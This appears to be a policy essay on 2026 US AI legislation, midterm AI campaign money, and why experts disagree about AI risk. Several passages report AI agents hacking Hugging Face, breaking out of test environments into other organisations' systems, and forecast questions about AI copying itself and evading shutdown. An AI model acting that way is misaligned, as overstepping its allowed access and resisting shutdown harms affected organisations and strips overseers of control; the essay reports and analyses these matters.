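Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has complicated the most serious attempts at a federal AI law. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft. It would have required audits of leading developers twice a year and imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected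 within days. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, including Fiefia, also opposed the freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected for a different reason, that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The case for preemption is stronger than its record in the Senate suggests. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate between Fiefia and Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. Small companies find such conflicts hardest to deal with and may withdraw from some states. The association also estimates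 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure is much weaker evidence, because most of it is extra tax revenue that the association assumes would come from faster adoption of AI.

Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as children's safety, fraud and deepfakes to the states. That division would give Schruers less than he wants, but Congress might be able to pass a law on frontier models without settling every other argument about state power.

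### The federal bills of autumn 2026

OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and in September a departing Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Members of Congress responded with new proposals and revived old ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
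| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep a way to shut advanced systems down |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents |
| Federal evaluation programme | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Assess and monitor AI systems |
| Draft from the Senate talks | Negotiators from both parties | Give developers a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws |
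| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence for good and pause the most advanced development until federal rules exist |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz and Kim (all Democrats) | Increase federal oversight of AI |

Five of the seven proposals had support from both parties. That matters because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The proposals also differed widely in strictness. The standards agency's guidelines would barely slow a developer down, whereas the ban's penalties include up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

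None of these proposals became law that autumn, but party-line votes did not defeat them. The House bills did not reach a floor vote. Obernolte and Trahan had split most of their draft into 11 bills because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it as a single bill. The Science Committee approved its bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, was still waiting for a hearing in another committee.

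Republican leaders were in no hurry to legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess without acting. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The House was therefore divided only partly along party lines, with Republican leaders on one side and most of the active Democrats and a fair number of Republicans on the other.

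The Senate talks broke down over how far the AI safety bill should go. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the dispute. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

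States' power to regulate AI was in dispute here too. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate calling for compulsory federal standards and independent audits, with states free to go further (ARI 2026). These groups might otherwise have been the bill's strongest supporters. Disputes over strictness and state power are the explanation that best fits the Senate case, although senators may have split over strictness partly along party lines.

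After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. Under her outline of 19 November, the federal rules would be a minimum, and stronger state laws would survive. Party control evidently affects what a bill contains even when it does not decide whether the bill passes. The argument over state power, which divided both parties in 2025, has also begun to follow party lines, and most Democratic proposals now treat federal rules as a minimum.

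Congress can still act across party lines on electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect customers from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). At least 20 senators from each party must have voted for it. But this was a procedural vote on a broader bill, and the bill would place no requirements on developers of frontier models.

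### What local officials wanted

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Their paper, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), gives the percentage who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75 | 84 |
| Republicans | 43 | 68 |
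| Partisan gap | 32 | 16 |

The measured gap halved in a year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most Republicans came to support regulation. Each survey questioned a new random sample, so some of the change could be due to chance. The 16-point narrowing has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap almost certainly shrank, but perhaps by much less than half.

Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI. They differed more over policy, and Democrats supported almost every measure more than Republicans did. Some, such as higher corporate taxes, wage subsidies and a universal basic income, would divide the parties even if they had nothing to do with AI. But Democrats were also more supportive of rules requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair.

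These officials largely agreed about AI's effects but disagreed about what the government should do. This is a problem for the view that people must agree about what AI does before they can agree on a response. Convincing a Republican official that AI is dangerous may achieve little if that official already thinks so and distrusts regulation. A proposal that relied less on new government powers might do better.

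The survey shows that the partisan gap among politicians can change, but it is a poor guide to Congress in 2026. Local officials do not vote on federal bills, and 52 per cent of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The survey also predates Trump's return to office and his campaign against state AI laws.

### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the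 $80 million Public First had raised came from Anthropic.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won. These totals overstate the success of the industry's side because Leading the Future gave widely to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. It did worse in competitive races.

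| Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York House primary | $8 million against from Leading the Future, $15 million for from Public First | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for from two pro-industry committees | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina House | Over $500,000 for from Leading the Future | Lost |
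| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana House | Over $500,000 for from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina House primary | Over $1.6 million for from Public First | Won, then kept her seat |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |

The sums for Graham and Wiener come from TechCrunch, as cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Graham's defeat was a surprise because South Carolina had voted for Trump by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats won almost everywhere the year Graham lost, and the money may have made no difference. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

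Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and the race is usually described as the industry's great success. But money alone did not decide it, since Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores and he still lost. The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman withdrew from a planned donation of another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

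Campaign spending also did not reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation that its donors opposed.

Both networks mostly stayed out of the general elections. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Influence costs less in a primary, because fewer people vote and a candidate's party label gives no advantage.

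Losing races does not prove that lobbying is weak. A bill to regulate AI needs the support of the House, 60 senators and the president, so opponents can stop it at any one of these points. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, thinks Leading the Future's real aim was to frighten politicians away from AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Voting records would not show whether some legislators kept quiet for that reason.

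Critics who suspect regulatory capture can also point to the other side's money. Anthropic is one of the few companies that a law on frontier models would cover, and it paid for much of the campaign to elect candidates who favour such a law. Public First's candidates may still be right about safety, but the contest was partly between two groups of AI investors and executives, so its results are a poor measure of what the public wanted.

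### Whether voters cared enough

*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because candidates often talk about a subject that changes few votes.

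The polls also seem to conflict. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But earlier polls described by HR NEWS had shown that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The most likely reason is that exit poll respondents were asked about one subject and could call it important without ranking it against others. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their effect on electricity prices. Voters who called the subject a major factor might have voted for the same party anyway.

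Local ballots give firmer evidence, but only about data centres rather than AI models. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that voters in 40 of 41 places rejected unchecked data centre development. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio alone, and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules.

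The low priority voters gave AI helps explain the earlier cases better than the later ones. In 2024 Newsom could veto SB 1047 without much fear of the public. By the autumn of 2026, ignoring AI had become riskier, and members of Congress were competing to propose bills. Even in the earlier cases, low priority is an incomplete explanation because it does not predict which side will win. An indifferent public would have let the Senate keep its ten-year ban on state laws as easily as strike it. Indifference helps whichever side is better organised. In California and New York that was probably the industry, but in the Senate it was a broad group that included state governments and child-safety campaigners.

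### New alliances and diverging leaders

People who agree on little else have cooperated on AI. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended the same AI conference in September (Janssen, 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*). The signatories of ARI's letter to the Senate include Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Fiefia runs a national task force on state AI policy with a Democratic legislator from Vermont. The letter is the best evidence because its signatories committed to specific demands. Appearing at the same conference is much easier, and Sanders announced his superintelligence ban with another progressive, not a Republican.

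Party leaders have moved apart on AI. Trump resists binding rules and prefers voluntary undertakings such as the accord he signed with AI executives in September, while many Democrats won in November by running against "Big Tech". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Democrats can now attack the AI industry and the Republican party together. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) still described worry about AI as not anchored in either party.

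Leaders' positions may be changing voters' minds. Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that when an issue becomes polarised, people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments. Pew found that worry shifted in opposite directions among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. This fits the pattern, but the polls cannot show how much of the shift came from leaders' influence and how much from people's reactions to the change of president.

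Not all Republicans have followed their leaders. Hawley and Obernolte continued to promote their bills, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Cruz as hoping the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in 2027. After the election, Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies blamed some Republicans for siding with the industry over their voters. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports his remark but concludes that the revolt against technology companies is now mainly Democratic.

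The new Congress will test more directly how much party division matters. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. If they all voted together, they would need only four Republican senators to pass an AI bill. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Hashim expects a law stricter than the FRONTIER Act within months and thinks Trump might sign it. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

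The Democrats also have to agree with one another. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Democrats' proposals range from technical standards to a system of charters like the one for banks, and from pacing advanced AI development to banning it. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

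## Finding out what the expert camps disagree about

The senators whose AI safety talks stalled in September 2026 were all trying to write a law, but they could not agree on its contents. Experts on AI risk similarly argue about measures such as testing and pauses, and they do not always know why they disagree.

Some disagreements are about facts, such as how likely a new model is to help somebody make a weapon. Others are about values, such as how long people should wait for a useful product in return for a little more safety. Others are about trust, such as whether a government agency would use new powers honestly. New evidence can resolve a disagreement about facts, but it can't settle how to weigh delay against danger, and people won't find it persuasive if they distrust whoever produced it.

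A mediator can use a few questions to tell whether a dispute comes from facts, values or distrust. The mediator can ask each side what observation would change its mind. If they can name one, they have a testable disagreement about facts. The mediator can also ask what each side would do if it accepted the other's probabilities. If they would still choose different policies, they differ in values. Finally, the mediator can ask opponents of a measure whether they would accept it if somebody else ran it. A yes suggests distrust.

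People often mix these in a single argument. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) begins with the fact that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiology would disappear as a profession within five years, and now admits he was wrong. The commentator concludes that politicians, who know even less, should not regulate AI based on such predictions. That conclusion is about whose forecasts deserve trust, so more facts about radiology would not settle it. Hinton was also more wrong about the jobs than about the technology. He says that about a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval, but hospitals responded to cheaper scans by doing more of them.

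Even people with the same information can report very different probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. One person might say one in six when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, counting only the known star, while another might say four in six when asked whether a star could come up, counting the unseen sides as well. Most uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance of this kind, so two experts' estimates may differ partly because they answered different questions.

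### An adversarial collaboration, step by step

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design tests meant to decide between their views (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used this method on AI risk in April and May 2023.

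The organisers began by choosing 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics had each put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested some of the concerned participants.

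"Sceptic" here means someone who doubts that catastrophe is likely. The sceptics still expected AI to become highly capable. Their median forecast was a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 per cent.

Everyone then forecast whether AI would cause human extinction or a collapse by 2100. A collapse meant that the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

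Over the next eight weeks the participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each of them had a video call with somebody from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views, then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The organisers wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. They and the participants collected about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into questions, which each person answered in about ten minutes each. Four questions got about an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

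For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28 per cent if it did. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to about 15.7 per cent if it does not, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20. A good crux is an event that could plausibly happen or not happen, and whose outcome would change her estimate substantially.

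The forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 moved very little:

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

Even this movement was only partly due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. The sceptics moved in both directions, so their median rose while their average fell.

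Misunderstanding does not explain the lack of agreement well either. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments in much the same way as the other group did itself. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for catastrophe was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to make advanced AI do what people intend, and that competition made developers careless.

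### What would have changed their minds

The table gives each group's median answers for five possible events before 2030.

| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
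| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The evaluators' finding was one of the strongest cruxes for the two groups together. It would make the sceptics ten times as worried, but they gave it only a 1 per cent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

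Each group would change its estimate most if people like its own members changed their minds. If leading safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group would lower its estimate to 6 per cent, while the sceptics would not change theirs. So trust mattered even in an exercise designed to be about facts. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people reasonably assume a trusted colleague who changes position has learned something important. But this means that a report from one group's experts may do little to persuade the other group.

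The groups' answers reflected different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slow and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that this question might also cover people who willingly follow AI advisers that serve them well, so participants may not all have been giving a date for a bad outcome.

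The gap in probabilities may also matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance. Someone who thinks this can support the same law as a concerned participant, even if they disagree about the odds.

With only 22 participants, many of the differences between cruxes could be due to chance. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how far apart experts are in general. It is better evidence about persuasion, since capable people hardly changed one another's views in weeks of moderated discussion.

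Its forecasts are now more than three years old, and AI agents have since broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory would. But these break-outs do not clearly meet the conditions in the evaluators' question, which also requires AI to copy itself and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues also foresaw that people who expect AI to be safe may assume that any such finding is true only in a technical sense. Asking the same 22 people the questions again would show whose views the events of 2026 had changed.

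### Whose forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but we can now check many shorter-term forecasts. In the tournament the sceptics came from, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI models reached that standard in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 33 per cent of the problems in a difficult programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert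 would need, that AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours, and while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

Superforecasters' expectations for AI have been moving closer to those of experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In mid-2025, superforecasters most often expected AI's impact by 2040 to match that of a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often compared it to a technology of the century, such as electricity. They also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, slightly sooner than the experts did. Among forecasters who assumed AGI would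 arrive this century, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

Those dates deserve some suspicion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a historical tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year, and the panel's medians of 21 and 24 years fall within that range.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than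 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the results suit his case. But he also scored his own forecasts, including one that gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of that mathematical success by the end of 2027.

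Forecasts made only a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On a test of hacking skill, however, the median was 20 points too low. Individual forecasters were also far too confident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the answer. His *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (2025) found that, on every question, many gave ranges so narrow and so different that at most half of those ranges could be right. This was true both of people who expected fast progress and of people who did not.

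Capability sceptics therefore have the worst record so far, but forecasts of a transformed society have not come true either. Todd says that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

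None of this shows whether the concerned group was right about catastrophe, because its members could be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will turn against people. For example, AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, the subject of one question in the table. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, but neither group expected such an achievement to change its estimate of the risk much.

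### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Members of the present-harms camp often argue that warnings about catastrophe distract from the damage AI is already doing. A *Nature* editorial in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes it in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) and asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

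The editorial's complaint holds only if talk about catastrophe has led politicians to pay attention to future dangers, and if present harms get less attention as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since attention to present harms could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without that talk.

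An experiment can deal with that problem by giving different people different things to read. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments online, with 10,800 people in total in the United States and the United Kingdom, and published the results in the journal PNAS in 2025. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and others about its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

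Participants began much more concerned about AI's present harms than about catastrophe. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

But critics were often talking about institutions. A survey participant can call every risk serious, whereas a committee with time for ten hearings has to choose its subjects, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both runaway AI and biased hiring software. Participants also reacted to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as questions the experiments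 leave open. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

Researchers could test this with public records by counting the hearings, grants and enforcement cases that dealt with present harms before and after the break-outs of summer 2026. They could then compare agencies that took up catastrophic risk with agencies that did not. If work on present harms declined only at the agencies that took up catastrophic risk, the critics would have a much stronger case.

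Legislators could also trade away some protection against present harms to get protection against catastrophe. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, for instance, paired audits of leading developers with a freeze on some state AI laws. Such a trade could happen even if people paid as much attention to present harms as before, so a survey about worry would not detect it.

### What AI 2027 and its critics agreed on

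*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. That July, people from both sides attended a two-day workshop at CSET and looked for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a list of what they agreed on, and in November *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out 11 points of agreement.

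Several were forecasts, and some of them look worse after the events of 2026. Both sides expected AI to match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, which still looks right. FrontierMath scores had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to Todd. But both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast failed more than two years early. They also said that until AI could do virtually everything people can, it would mostly function as a tool and would not operate alone for long. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face do not fit that description well.

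The two sides also agreed that AI of that strength would probably not arrive before 2029, though *AI 2027* agreed "only barely". This point is now in doubt. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the scenario's events for the end of 2027 would happen between about spring 2028 and early 2029. It is too early to judge the two sides' agreement that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that in 2029 it might still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight. Their agreement that AI able to do nearly everything would not be a normal technology is untested, because no such AI exists yet.

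The practical points of agreement have held up better. Both sides held that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. The incidents of 2026 support this. Both sides also opposed letting AI control critical systems, and wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and Narayanan's warning in September 2026 about AI improving AI without people suggests that this point has become more important to him. Only their view that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good looks harder to apply now, though both sides had also warned against adopting AI everywhere as fast as possible.

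These recommendations survived because they didn't depend on knowing whose forecast was right, but that also limits how far they go. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved, while the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, expects those controls to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that there are strict limits to the speed of progress. Most of the agreement covered the next few years, so it may shrink as those years pass.

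### Sorting the dispute over mandatory testing

Suppose four legislators are considering a bill that would require an outside body to test every new frontier model before release, which would delay each model by a month.

Ana thinks that 3 per cent of new models would cause $100 billion of damage each if nobody tested them, and that the tests would catch half of those models. She therefore expects testing to prevent 0.03 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $1.5 billion, of damage per model. She puts the cost of a month's delay at $1 billion, so she supports the bill. The other three oppose it.

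| Legislator | Where they differ from Ana | Kind of disagreement | What might change their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Thinks only 0.5% of models are that dangerous, so testing prevents $0.25 billion of damage | Fact | Evidence that dangerous models are more common |
| Carla | Gives twice as much weight to people who have to wait for better models, so delay costs $2 billion | Value | A test that works as well in two weeks |
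| David | Expects the leading companies to control the testing body and use it to hold back newcomers | Trust | A different testing body |

A vote count would put Ben, Carla and David in one camp, but an argument that persuaded one of them might not persuade the other two. A study of how often models fail safety tests might persuade Ben. It wouldn't change Carla's vote, because she already accepts Ana's figures. Halving the delay could change her vote, because the cost to her would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, which is less than the $1.5 billion of damage prevented.

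The real dispute includes all three kinds of disagreement. When Andreessen says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, he is making a factual claim about how many people a delay would harm and giving those people great weight compared with the people an unsafe model might harm. The present-harms and catastrophe-focused camps could both support testing but disagree about whether to spend limited time testing models for bias or for whether they help with biological weapons. That disagreement is largely about values, but the camps also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

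The main factual question is how much a passed test proves. Kapoor and colleagues all want independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, but they also expect AI to be misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss. An evaluation team could partly answer this question by having someone train hidden dangerous behaviour into trial models and counting how often the testers found it. The result would not show how well tests detect dangers that nobody has thought of.

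Forecasts are a poor guide to what the camps disagree about. The concerned participants in the 2023 study gave an 80 per cent chance that the United States would, by 2030, require testing before deployment, and the sceptics gave 10 per cent. Neither group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have changed if the United States had introduced this requirement. Participants may still have thought testing was useful. They answered in ten minutes, and a participant might have believed both that testing reduces danger and that governments would require it only if AI had become more frightening, in which case the two effects could cancel out.

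David's objection needs a different remedy, because he doubts the people who would produce the test results. He might accept the same tests from a body that took no money from the leading companies and published how long it took to test each developer's models. He could then check whether newcomers had to wait longer.

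## Writing a demand that opposed camps can sign

People can support or oppose the same testing bill for different reasons. Someone drafting a demand for opposed camps can therefore look for a measure that each camp wants for its own reasons, and leave those reasons out of the text.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people support the same measure for different reasons. One person may want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another because these species keep ecosystems stable, and another because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. All three can back the same law without giving up their own reasons or accepting anyone else's.

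One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to agree on how to punish federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that deterred crime best, but nobody had evidence of how small changes in a sentence affected crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein warns that those sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, so agreement on a measure does not make it a good one.

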